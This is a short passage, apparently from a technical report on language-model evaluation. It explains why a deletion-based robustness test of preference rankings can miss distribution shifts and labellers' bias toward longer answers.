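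Finding no reversal in the test does not prove that the order is stable. The approximation can miss a damaging set of votes, and deletion covers only some of the possible shifts. It can't introduce new kinds of prompt, and it spreads the freed probability over everything that remains instead of moving it to the worst contexts. In the running example, bringing A and B level by deletion requires removing every easy prompt, which is 70% of the data, but moving 35% of the probability from easy to rare prompts has the same effect.

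The test would also fail to detect the labellers' habit of choosing long answers. Removing A's learned lead in that example would require deleting about 7% of the comparisons, all of them votes for the longer answer. By this measure, the order that puts A first is sturdier than MT-bench's, even though B is the better policy.
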